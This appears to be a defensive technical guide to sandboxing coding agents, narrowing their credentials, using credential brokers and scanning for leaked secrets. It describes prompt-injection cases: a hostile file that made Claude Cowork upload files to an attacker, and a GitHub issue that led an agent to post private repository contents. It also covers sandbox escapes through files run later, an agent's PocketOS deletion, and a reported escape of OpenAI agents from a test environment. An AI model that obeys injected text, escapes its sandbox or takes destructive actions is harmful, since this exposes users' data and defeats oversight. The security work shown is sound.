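| `npm test` | The tests start but can't read `.env`, so they have no database password. Codex also blocks connections to the developer's own machine, so a local database needs an exception |
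| `cat .env` | The command gets an error, as would a script that tried to open the file |
| `npm install new-package` | The download works, but npm also writes to a cache in the home folder, which fails until the developer moves the cache to a temporary folder. Installation scripts can't read the SSH keys or contact other hosts |
| `git commit` | It fails because `.git` is read-only. Codex can ask to run it outside the sandbox |
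| `git push` | It fails because the code host isn't on the list. Codex can ask, or the developer can push from another terminal |
| `rm -rf ~/` | If the project is in the home folder, its working files are lost. The `.git` folder and the rest of the home folder survive |

The outcome in the last row is much better than losing a home directory, as happened in 2025 and 2026, although uncommitted work still needs a backup. Having to leave the sandbox for `git commit` and `git push` is a nuisance, but it lets the developer check the changes for secrets before approving. Getting the tests to run takes more work, because the developer has to give them a throwaway password in a file the policy doesn't block. This also keeps the real password and the payment key out of the test output.

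### What the sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox policy protects only the files it names, so under this one a command can still read a password in a configuration file, an old commit or Claude Code's saved approvals. Making `.git` read-only prevents changes to the history, but a command can still search it for secrets.

File rules also have no effect on environment variables. If a developer starts the agent from a shell that holds `GITHUB_TOKEN`, sandboxed commands may inherit it. Claude Code's sandbox can remove chosen variables before each command runs, but Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials, so the developer has to name each one.

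Stolen data can leave through an allowed site, as it did through GitHub in the Nx theft. The npm registry in this policy also carries that risk, because it accepts packages as well as supplying them. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs in a virtual machine. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own service, and a hostile file in the user's folder got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the service was on its list of allowed sites. Anthropic now has a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use everything the site offers.

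Some parts of an agent may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools, MCP servers or hooks, so a setting that makes `cat` fail may not stop the file-reading tool. A `Read` deny rule is better because it applies to both. No sandbox changes what the agent's software sends to the model, so a password that a command prints still reaches the provider.

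A sandboxed agent can usually edit the project's scripts, so its changes can cause harm outside the sandbox if the developer later runs one with full access. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) discusses a series of seven sandbox escapes, most of which worked through files that another program ran later, without breaking the sandbox itself. Claude Code and Codex protect some of the riskiest files, such as Git hooks and their own settings, but neither can protect every build script without stopping ordinary work. Developers should read changes to scripts and editor settings before running anything outside the sandbox.

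### Defaults in late 2026

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, but Codex's is on in its default mode. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off; the command `/sandbox` turns it on | On |
| Reading | The whole computer, including credential files | Not limited to the project, apparently |
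| Writing | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Network | No hosts allowed at first; a new host needs approval | Off |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, which runs Linux on Windows | Has its own Windows sandbox |
| If the limits can't be enforced | Runs commands without a sandbox | Refuses policies it can't enforce |

For Claude Code, the rows on reading, writing and the network describe its sandbox once it is on. Turning it on still leaves the SSH and AWS folders readable, so the developer should deny access to those as well. It is also worth turning on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which stops it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. For unattended runs, Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough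 and recommends putting the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer cloud machines that keep some secrets away from the agent. OpenAI writes that Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine, and Anthropic describes a proxy that checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the agreed branch.

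Other agents vary widely in whether and how they sandbox commands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that Codex and Gemini CLI have built-in operating-system sandboxes, while OpenCode relies on rules about commands. Hermes has no built-in operating-system sandbox, so its isolation depends on which of six environments the user runs it in. A popular agent therefore doesn't necessarily run its commands in a sandbox.

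### Published measurements

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. For the developer with 200 prompts a day, that reduction would cut the time spent on them from 33 minutes to about five. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or how it counted prompts, and the figure measures convenience, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may still improve safety indirectly by reducing approval fatigue.

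Commey measured protection on macOS with 74 attacks, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent completely.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a person to review |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 66 | – |
| The same list and an ordinary command sandbox | 56 | – |
| Commey's design | 2 | 14 |

The ordinary sandbox stopped only ten more attacks than the list, which shows that adding a standard sandbox to a list of allowed commands leaves many gaps for a determined attacker. The sandbox's three-in-four failure rate isn't an estimate of how often sandboxes fail in practice, because Commey chose attacks that exploit a particular weakness, in which a check approves one thing (such as a file name) and the command then acts on another. Some of these attacks reuse an old approval or leave a file for another program to run, which a command sandbox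 isn't built to prevent.

In Commey's design, the agent can't open files or connections directly. It sends each request to a broker, which identifies the file, program or address involved before deciding. Both attacks that succeeded hid a secret in traffic to an allowed address. If a tired reviewer approved all 14 held requests, 16 attacks would succeed, still far fewer than 56. The design also reduces functionality. The prototype completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, but only four of seven longer workflows.

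Wang and Zheng ran simpler checks. Sandlock correctly allowed or blocked all ten actions they tried, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders. Python, Node and two common build and test tools also ran after getting access to their temporary folders. Both papers test their authors' own software, so the results still lack independent confirmation.

The study of Claw-like agents compared complete products. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 70% of tasks on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, which has a sandbox and several other defences. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to features that SeClaw leaves out. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every product. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the sandbox, but it suggests that more restrictive software matters most when the model is easy to mislead.

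None of these tests compares how many programming tasks the same agent completes with and without a sandbox. A team could measure this by rerunning some finished tasks both ways and counting the failures and the sandbox exceptions it had to add.

### Broken builds and false confidence

The most practical objection to sandboxes is that they break normal work, and Anthropic lists many cases for Claude Code. Docker commands don't work in its sandbox, Git over SSH fails on macOS, and most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't reach even allowed hosts. On Linux, a sandboxed test also can't connect directly to a database on the same machine. In the order database example, Claude Code would have to run the test outside the sandbox, even though the test may print the password. Putting the agent and a throwaway database in the same container or virtual machine avoids the need for this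 exception.

Sandbox exceptions tend to allow more than intended. An exception for every Docker command covers anything Docker can do, which may include changing files across the machine. An exception for a script in the project is little safer if the agent can edit the script first. If the developer once chose "don't ask again" for a command, the saved rule also lets Claude Code retry that command outside the sandbox without a prompt.

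Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Better defaults would probably help people who have never used a sandbox more than easier setup would.

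The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis thinks real adoption is lower. Some respondents may also have been wrong about whether they were using a sandbox. Codex users can be in a sandbox without having chosen one, and some of the seven people who said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient may have been using Claude Code without turning its sandbox on.

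A partial sandbox can give users false confidence. *Harness Engineering* quotes the documentation of the coding agent PI, whose developers decided against a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a good reason to state clearly what a sandbox covers, but a weak reason to go without one, since even a partial sandbox can stop an accidental deletion of the home folder. Stronger isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security tools couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them event logs but not live monitoring.

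In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment that should have isolated them, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

### Testing the sandbox

A sandbox can be off, or its policy can contain a typo, without any visible sign. The checks below take about ten minutes. They must use fake secrets, because a failed check sends the secrets to the model's provider. The developer should decline any offer to retry a command outside the sandbox.

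1. **Read a planted secret.** Save a made-up string in a file that the policy should block, such as `~/.aws/sandbox-test`, and read it from an ordinary terminal to confirm that it is there. Then ask the agent to run `cat ~/.aws/sandbox-test`, which should fail. In Claude Code, ask Claude to run it, because commands typed after `!` usually run outside the sandbox.
2. **Try other ways to read it.** Ask the agent to open the file with its file-reading tool, then to run a short script in the project that prints it. If only the `cat` command fails, the protection has a gap.
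3. **Write outside the project.** Ask the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`. If the file appears, delete it and check the settings.
4. **Contact a blocked address.** With the policy above, `curl https://example.com` should fail and `curl https://registry.npmjs.org` should work. If both fail, the network may simply be down. Then try `curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com`, which skips the proxy. If this works, any program can get around the list of hosts.
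5. **Look for inherited variables.** Before starting the agent, set a variable such as `FAKE_TOKEN` to a second made-up string, then ask the agent to run `printenv FAKE_TOKEN`. If the string appears, real tokens in that shell probably reach sandboxed commands too.
6. **Search the records.** Look for both strings in the session transcript and the agent's logs. Don't type either string into a prompt, or the search will find the prompt.

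Codex users can run most of these checks without using the model. On Linux, for example, `codex sandbox linux cat ~/.aws/sandbox-test` runs `cat` under Codex's sandbox, and adding `--permissions-profile orders` before `cat` selects the policy above. The macOS version can also log what the sandbox blocked, which helps when a build fails for no obvious reason.

The checks need repeating after the agent is updated, the policy changes or the setup moves to another machine. On a CI runner, a script in the same sandbox as the agent can try to read the planted secret and reach the blocked address at the start of every job, and stop the job if either attempt succeeds.

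## Reducing the credentials an agent can reach

A sandbox can hide a secret from an agent's commands, but the secret still grants the same access, and the agent can reach it again whenever the sandbox is off or has a gap. Deleting the secret, or replacing it with one that grants less access, reduces the risk whether or not the sandbox is working. To do this, developers need to know which secrets are on their machines, and most probably underestimate how many there are.

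### What a worm found on 6,943 machines

The largest inventory of developers' secrets comes from data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a worm (self-replicating malware) that spread through hundreds of npm packages on 24 November 2025. When a developer or a CI runner installed an infected package, the worm collected environment variables and credential files and published them on GitHub. GitGuardian analysed the files from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets. At least 3,760 still worked when the company tested them, about one for every two machines.

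Each working secret appeared in about eight places, such as shell startup files, build output and tool caches. GitGuardian's annual report places all eight on the same machine, but the number per machine may be lower. According to GitGuardian's original analysis, the worm also reused stolen GitHub tokens to publish other victims' files, which spread copies of those tokens. Even so, deleting a key from `.env` will often leave another copy somewhere.

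GitGuardian gives conflicting figures for the share of machines that held more than ten secrets, about 30% in its report and 44% on its web page. The chart on the web page supports 44%, and shows that 29% held more than 20. The chart's totals also add up to at least 125,000 secrets, nearly four times the number of unique ones, so it must count some secrets more than once.

These machines may not be typical of those people run coding agents on. They had all installed an infected JavaScript package, most of them on the same day. GitGuardian classed 59% as CI runners, which install packages many times a day and so had more chances to be infected. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* puts only 23% of infections on developers' machines. The worm also needed a GitHub token to publish what it stole, which is one reason GitHub tokens were so common among the working secrets.

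Other features of the attack make the count too low. The worm's search of local files ran on only about two-thirds of machines, its collector for cloud credentials almost always found nothing, and it didn't look in agents' memory folders. Some owners had also replaced their keys before GitGuardian tested them. The data is good evidence that installing a single package can expose many secrets, but it's a poor estimate of how many secrets a particular developer has.

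### Keys in MCP configuration files

Connecting an agent to more tools usually means storing more keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked. About one in seven of the working secrets was a PostgreSQL connection string.

The official setup guides that GitGuardian criticises encouraged this, and some put the key in the command that starts the server. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks also tell developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

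The earlier figure that 88% of MCP servers need credentials comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer's team at the security company Astrix downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify them.

| What the README file mentions | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| OAuth, which can issue limited, short-lived tokens | 8.5% |
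| Credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% |
| Any credentials | 88% |

About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The 88% includes the unknown group, and Skverer warns that the model probably misclassified some servers that mention credentials without needing them. The ratio of static keys to OAuth is more reliable. Among the servers whose credential type the model could identify, about six in seven used static keys. Astrix sells credential management. The survey is from 2025, so OAuth may be more common now.

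### Making an inventory

An inventory for an agent should list every secret its processes can reach, even those the task doesn't need. The usual places are `.env` files, environment variables, shell history and the agent's own settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* adds easily forgotten files such as `.git-credentials`, `.npmrc`, `.docker/config.json`, `.kube/config` and the folders where Google's and Microsoft's cloud tools save logins. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) also mentions chats where developers pasted in tokens that an agent had asked for.

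The developer should write down each secret's name, its locations, what it permits, when it expires and who uses it, but not its value. It is safer to do this by hand or with a local scanner than to ask the agent, which might print the secrets. An inventory for the order database project might look like this:

| Secret | Where it is | What it permits | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | `.env`, shell history | Full control of the live order database | Replace it with a password for a throwaway test database |
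| Payment key | `.env`, MCP settings | Charges and refunds | Use the payment company's test key, or a credential broker |
| AWS key | `.aws/credentials` | Administrator access | Delete it and log in for a short session when necessary |
| npm token | `.npmrc` | Publishing the team's packages | Revoke it and publish from the CI system |
| GitHub token from a finished project | Shell startup file | Changes to every repository | Revoke it |

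### Deleting secrets and giving the agent its own account

Deleting unused secrets comes first because it takes the least work and breaks nothing still in use. The developer has to revoke the secret at the service that issued it, since deleting a local copy leaves the others working. Many services show when someone last used a key. If nobody has used it for months, the team can disable it for a week before deleting it, in case a quarterly job depends on it.

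The agent needs its own account at each service it uses, so that the team can see what the agent did and immediately revoke its access without locking out the developer. If the agent borrows the developer's account, the service can't distinguish their actions.

A separate account helps much less if it has broad rights. PostHog, which makes analytics software, had a bot account with write access to repositories across its GitHub organisation. According to SpecterOps' *Graph the Planet* (2026), an attacker used the bot's stolen GitHub token to reach more credentials, including an npm token, and then used that token to infect packages with Shai-Hulud 2.

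### Narrowing what each credential permits

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs for its job. Few teams achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed. The risk is smaller than the 1% figure suggests, because cloud services divide access into thousands of permissions and many of the unused ones are harmless. But an unused permission to delete a database could lead to very expensive damage, and removing it doesn't affect the program's work.

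Agents don't reliably choose the less powerful option. In the same paper's test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough. Leaving the powerful tool out is therefore safer than telling the agent to avoid it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which a team can narrow an agent's rights. In the order project, they could work as follows:

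- The agent has a tool for querying the database but none for changing its structure.
- It can use that tool only while the task involves the database.
- A query can read the `orders` table but not `customers`.
- The tool removes card numbers and email addresses from the results before the model receives them.
- If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second one gets no more access than its part needs.

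The first and third are easy to set up with an ordinary database account and worth doing in almost every project. Matching rights to each step is harder because the software has to work out what the step needs, and a hostile or unclear request can lead it to allow too much. There is also no agreed way to compare such systems. The paper recommends measuring not only attacks prevented but also wrongly refused actions, extra work for users and delays, since developers will probably turn off a system that keeps getting in their way.

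Services also limit how narrow a credential can be. Railway, for example, listed no token for managing web domains alone. If a service doesn't offer a narrow enough token, the team can keep the broader one away from the agent and have a person do the work.

### OAuth, workload identity and shorter lifetimes

A short-lived token expires by itself, so a copy left in a log or session transcript soon stops working. There are two common ways to get one without storing a permanent key for each service.

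OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without telling it their password. The user logs in to the service in a browser and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the program an access token. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that scopes cover types of operation rather than particular tasks. For example, a scope may let an agent issue refunds, but it can't limit the agent to the one refund the user asked for. An OAuth token is also normally a bearer secret, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires.

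Workload identity is for programs that run on a cloud platform or a CI runner. The platform signs a statement about the program, such as which repository and branch a job belongs to. The job sends the statement to a cloud service, which checks the signature and returns a temporary credential, so the team has no permanent key to store or lose. But other code in the same job can often request a credential too, so a malicious package may still get one while the job runs. Ganesan adds that workload identity is poorly suited to developers' laptops.

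Credentials can have very short lifetimes when software renews them. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a system that uses 60-second tokens to give agents access to Kubernetes, which manages containers on groups of machines. A token should last long enough for its task, or a long job will fail partway through. Whatever renews the token must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with access to a permanent renewal key can keep getting new tokens as old ones expire.

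### A permanent administrator key and a one-hour token

Suppose a thief steals the agent's credential for the live order database, and the team notices 20 days later. What the thief can do depends on the credential's rights and lifetime.

| Credential | Before a one-hour token would expire | Over the rest of the 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent administrator key | Read, change or delete everything, and create another account | The same, for about 480 hours in total |
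| One-hour administrator token | The same | Nothing with the token, but the new account still works |
| Permanent read-only key | Copy every table it covers | Keep copying new orders |
| One-hour read-only token | Copy every table it covers | Nothing |

The one-hour read-only token is much safer than the administrator key, but it doesn't prevent data theft. If the tables hold 12 gigabytes and a thief can copy 20 megabytes a second, copying them takes ten minutes. A token stolen at a random point in its hour has at least ten minutes left five times out of six. Shortening the token's life to five minutes would prevent a complete copy but not a partial one. Restricting it to a table without customer data would be more effective, because a thief couldn't use it to copy any of that data.

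Giving a credential a short lifetime helps most when a thief finds it later, for example in a month-old transcript or commit. To limit immediate damage, it helps most to narrow what the credential can do. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a one-minute token would have lasted long enough to allow it.

Malware that stays on the machine can also steal each new token as it arrives. GitGuardian (2026) reports that Amazon's Q extension for the VS Code editor started MCP servers listed in a downloaded project without asking the developer. Those servers inherited the developer's live AWS credentials, including temporary session tokens. Wiz disclosed the flaw in June 2026, and Amazon has fixed it.

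### How a credential broker handles a request

Most credential brokers for agents are proxies that add a key to the agent's web requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one that runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox where the agent works, and OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar one for containers that OpenAI hosts.

Suppose the agent in the order project needs to look up a payment, and the payment company's service is at `api.payments.example`.

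1. The developer stores the real key with the broker and adds a rule that the key may go only to `api.payments.example`.
2. In the sandbox, the variable `PAYMENT_KEY` contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The model proposes a command such as `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY" https://api.payments.example/v1/payments/123`. The shell replaces the variable's name with the placeholder.
4. The sandbox sends the request to the broker, which decrypts it and compares the destination with its rules.
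5. The destination matches, so the broker swaps the placeholder for the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
6. The payment company handles it as a normal request and replies. The broker passes the reply back to the agent.

If the agent prints `PAYMENT_KEY` or writes it into a test file, only the placeholder leaks. If hostile text causes the agent to send the variable's value to an attacker's server, the attacker also gets only the placeholder, because the broker finds no matching rule.

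A reply can still reveal the real key if the service repeats what it received, as some debugging pages do. OpenAI's documentation has an example that uses a dummy key and a public test service that returns each request's headers. Anyone setting up a broker can run the same test to see whether the dummy key comes back. Some brokers remove keys from replies, but Varlock, which makes one, doesn't treat this as a firm boundary.

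Brokers can also handle SSH keys. Docker lets programs in the sandbox ask the developer's machine to sign an SSH login, so they can use the private key but can't copy it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) considers this too powerful, since the agent could log in to any server that accepts the key. The paper's broker runs the SSH command itself, and only if the server, the user and the start of the command match a rule.

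### Evidence that brokers keep keys out of reach

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a broker made by Corvic, where the researchers work. In September 2026, they ran 16 checks from inside the agent's environment. They looked for keys in environment variables and common credential files, and sent requests to services that repeat the headers they receive. No key appeared in any check, and a request to GitHub through the broker worked.

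This is reasonable evidence that the broker does its basic job. But the researchers used only two connections and chose the checks themselves, and they didn't test redirects or a hostile service at an approved address. The second connection failed because the service expected the key in the URL and the broker put it in a header. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work.

*API Secrets* also rates eight risks with and without a broker, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, though their pattern is plausible.

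| Risk | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A program finds a credential where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| Hostile text steers the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The credential permits too much | 20 | 15 |

*Caging the Agents* (2026) shows why a team might want a broker even without an attack. An audit of agents at a healthcare company found credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. The new design moves the credentials to a small proxy next to each agent, so the agent's own container holds none.

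A broker must also run somewhere the agent can't get at it. Varlock warns that its local proxy runs as the same user as the agent, so a determined agent could start a process outside the proxy and fetch the secrets directly. Infisical, which makes another broker, puts the agent in an operating-system sandbox whose only route out is the proxy.

### Misusing access without seeing the key

The main limit of a broker is that an agent can misuse access without seeing the key. If the rule for `api.payments.example` allows every kind of request, hostile text can still lead the agent to request refunds, and the broker will add the key to each request.

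GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents in response to events in a repository, had this kind of problem in July 2026. According to GitGuardian, researchers at Noma Labs posted a public issue that asked the agent for information from other repositories. The agent had permission to read a private repository, so it fetched a file from there and posted the contents in a public comment. No credential leaked. A broker would not have kept the file private, but limiting the agent to the public repository would have.

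A broker might have helped at PocketOS, because the agent wouldn't have found a working token in an unrelated file. But the deletion could still have gone through if the developers had given the agent brokered access to Railway. Dodds, who promotes a broker called Kody, acknowledges that the token's excessive rights were a separate problem.

A broker can reduce this risk by checking more than the destination. CapSeal's rules cover the request's method, its address and the structure of its contents, so a rule could allow the agent to look up payments but not refund them. Some services accept every operation at the same address, so the broker has to inspect the contents of those requests. Someone must write these rules and update them when the service changes. If the service offers a read-only key, giving the broker that key is simpler and less error-prone than writing rules.

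### Setup costs and broken tools

A broker that changes encrypted requests has to decrypt them first, so every program in the sandbox must trust the broker's certificate. Some programs keep their own lists of trusted certificates and need separate settings. Others ignore the proxy and connect directly, so their requests fail in a sandbox that blocks direct connections. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in `fetch()` connects directly by default.

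A web proxy also can't supply most database passwords, because database drivers usually bypass it. The order test therefore still needs a throwaway database or a short-lived account. According to Infisical's *Agent Proxy* documentation, the company's platform can create temporary database credentials on demand.

Docker's documentation lists smaller problems. Some tools check a key's format when they start and reject an ordinary placeholder. If the broker fetches a key from another password store, it keeps the value for 55 minutes by default, so replacing the key may cause errors until the old value expires. Some login methods still put the real token in the sandbox, so the developer should check the running sandbox for real tokens.

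Putting many keys in one place also makes that place more valuable to an attacker. GitGuardian found a flaw in the MCP hosting company Smithery that exposed a token. The token gave control over more than 3,000 MCP servers and access to thousands of customers' keys. A local broker with a few keys is a much smaller target.

For one developer with one test database, deleting old keys and using a throwaway password is probably enough. A broker is easier to justify for agents that run unattended, read outside text or need a real key for a paid service.

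### A proposal for hardware-bound agent credentials

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, proposes replacing copyable keys with ones that never leave a secure chip. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in to a website by having their device sign a challenge. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, but an agent can't use one unattended because each login requires a person's fingerprint, face or PIN.

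In the proposal, a separate program on the developer's machine controls a different key for each service. The developer uses their passkey to sign a mandate listing what the agent may do and until when. When the agent contacts a service, its software takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a false one. The program then checks the mandate and has the chip sign the request. For risky actions, such as publishing a package, it also asks the developer to approve the specific action on their phone.

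No experiment has tested the design so far. Ganesan argues from five past incidents that it would have blocked three, including Shai-Hulud and the Nx theft, and contained the other two. But Ganesan also used these incidents to work out what the design needed. The verdict on Nx also assumes that the developer's disk holds no credentials, which would require every service to support the scheme or work through a broker.

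Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has built the full system, measured its speed or formally checked its security. Ganesan also notes that the chip prevents copying, but most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware might be able to request one. Users could also tire of the phone approvals, as they do of other prompts.

Developers can already get part of this protection for SSH. Some hardware security keys can hold an SSH key that nobody can copy and works only when a person touches the device. An agent that runs `git push` with such a key has to wait for the touch. This is inconvenient when the agent runs overnight, but it gives the developer a chance to review the commits first.

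## Scanning for secrets and responding to a leak

Some secrets will leak even from a careful setup, so somebody has to notice the leak and make the secret useless. A secret scanner is a program that searches code, history or logs for strings that look like secrets. It can help people notice a leak, but it doesn't disable the leaked secret, which is the step where most teams fail.

### How scanners recognise a secret

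Secrets with a known format are the easiest to find. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for an AWS access key, followed by a fixed number of characters. A scanner can search for these with a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern. Some keys also include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest. If the scanner repeats the calculation and gets a different result, the string is a typo or an invented example.

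Passwords have no format, so scanners often look for randomness instead. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$, and the result is in bits per character. In the password `orders2026`, the characters `r` and `2` each appear twice in ten, and six others appear once:

$$H = 2 \times 0.2 \times \log_2 5 + 6 \times 0.1 \times \log_2 10 \approx 2.92$$

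| String | What it is | Length | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders2026` | A password that a person chose | 10 | 2.92 |
| `getOrderByCustomerId` | An ordinary function name | 20 | 3.65 |
| `k7Qz2mXv9TbR4wLk8NfY2hJd` | An invented random token | 24 | 4.42 |

A scanner with a threshold of 4 bits flags only the token. A threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag the function name and much of the other code. A string of $n$ characters can't score above $\log_2 n$, so a string shorter than 16 characters can't reach 4 bits even if it is completely random.

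A machine-learned classifier can use the surrounding code. It may learn that `orders2026` is probably a secret after `password =` and probably harmless after `table_name =`. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoy credentials, lists gitleaks as an example of pattern matching, TruffleHog as an example of patterns combined with entropy, and GitGuardian as an example of classification. GitHub switched its password alerts to a new classifier in October 2026. According to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), the classifier uses the code around a string to find credentials without a recognisable format.

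Some scanners test whether a key is valid by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. This works well for large providers but badly for databases. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists PostgreSQL connection strings among its generic patterns, which have no validity checks. A credential that fails the test may still work, since a firewall may block the scanner but not somebody already inside the network.

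### Precision and recall

A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and its recall is the share of the real secrets that it finds. Suppose the order project's repository contains ten real secrets, six of them provider keys and four of them passwords.

| | Known formats only | Known formats and generic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Real secrets found | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 15 |
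| Precision | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% | 9 ÷ 24 = 38% |
| Recall | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |

The stricter scanner suits a check that interrupts a developer at every commit, because people start to ignore a check that is usually wrong. The other scanner is better for a yearly audit, because reading 15 false alarms takes perhaps half an hour and the three extra secrets it finds are all passwords that the stricter scanner can't find. Even very low precision can be acceptable if someone reads every alert. When Li and colleagues searched for skills that print secrets, only 5.1% of the cases they reviewed were real.

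Recall is harder to measure than precision, because it requires a complete list of the secrets and nobody has one for a real repository. A published recall figure therefore depends on how the researchers made their list.

### How scanners did on Claude Code's settings files

Apiiro ran gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 public settings files in which it had found secrets. According to IT Post, gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215, which implies that both flagged only 300. Running both scanners would catch 81% of the files, compared with 50% for gitleaks alone and 57% for TruffleHog alone.

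Most of the misses were passwords inside commands. In a saved approval, the password may follow `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p`, and it has no distinctive format for a scanner that looks for key formats to match. Recall for individual secrets may be lower than these figures suggest, because a scanner that finds one secret in a file may miss another. Apiiro also made the list of secrets itself, so the test might favor its own methods.

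Cornelißen advises teams to check whether their scanner recognises passwords in command lines. The simplest way is to save a made-up command with a made-up password in a scratch file and scan it. If the scanner misses it, this command searches the settings folder for two of the common forms:

```
grep -rlE 'PGPASSWORD=[^$]|sshpass -p' .claude
```

The scan lists the names of matching files without printing the passwords, so an agent can run it safely. It will sometimes flag a harmless command.

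### Comparisons of gitleaks and TruffleHog

Little of the recent evidence is fully independent. Three comparisons from the past year all come from researchers who also built their own scanner, but their results for the two established tools are still useful.

*IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on the text of GitHub issues. *Argus* (2025) counted false alarms in ten popular repositories. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) generated fake credentials of ten types and also scanned real code.

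| Test | gitleaks | TruffleHog |
|---|---|---|
| *IssueGuard*, precision on issue text | 49% | 55% |
| *IssueGuard*, recall on issue text | 90% | 94% |
| *Argus*, false alarms in ten repositories | 635 | 370 |
| Mishra, false alarms in three outside projects | 12 | 27 |
| Mishra, credential types found when each key stood alone | 8 or 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Apiiro, settings files flagged | 50% | 57% |

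The two tools rank differently from test to test, so a single benchmark isn't enough to choose between them. The drop in recall from 90% or more on issue text to about half on settings files matters more. It suggests that a scanner's reputation from ordinary code and text isn't a reliable guide to how well it works on the files agents write.

Mishra's tests also explain some of the misses. Version 8.21.2 of gitleaks looks for certain characters after a key, such as a quotation mark or a space. For six of the nine key types it could detect, it missed the key if a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand came next. Keys in web addresses and logs are often followed by an ampersand. TruffleHog didn't have this problem, but it detected an AWS access key only when the matching secret key was nearby. This is reasonable, since the access key is useless without the secret key.

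Mishra's own scanner found all ten types of key. But each tool found either every key of a type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations rather than hundreds. None of the differences between tools was statistically significant, so Mishra doesn't rank them.

Classifiers look promising for passwords. The one in *IssueGuard* reached 92% precision and 93% recall on the same issue text, although its developers chose the test. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, report that GitHub's classifier raised "weighted acceptance" by 11.5% and cut the median scan time by 86%. Acceptance presumably measures how people respond to the alerts, which is closer to precision than to recall, and it doesn't measure how many passwords the classifier misses.

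### What each place to scan can still prevent

| Where the scan runs | What it can still prevent | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends text to the model | Copies at the provider and in later output | A command has printed the secret |
| Before a commit | Entry into Git history | The provider and the transcript have it |
| At push | Publication | It is in the developer's local history |
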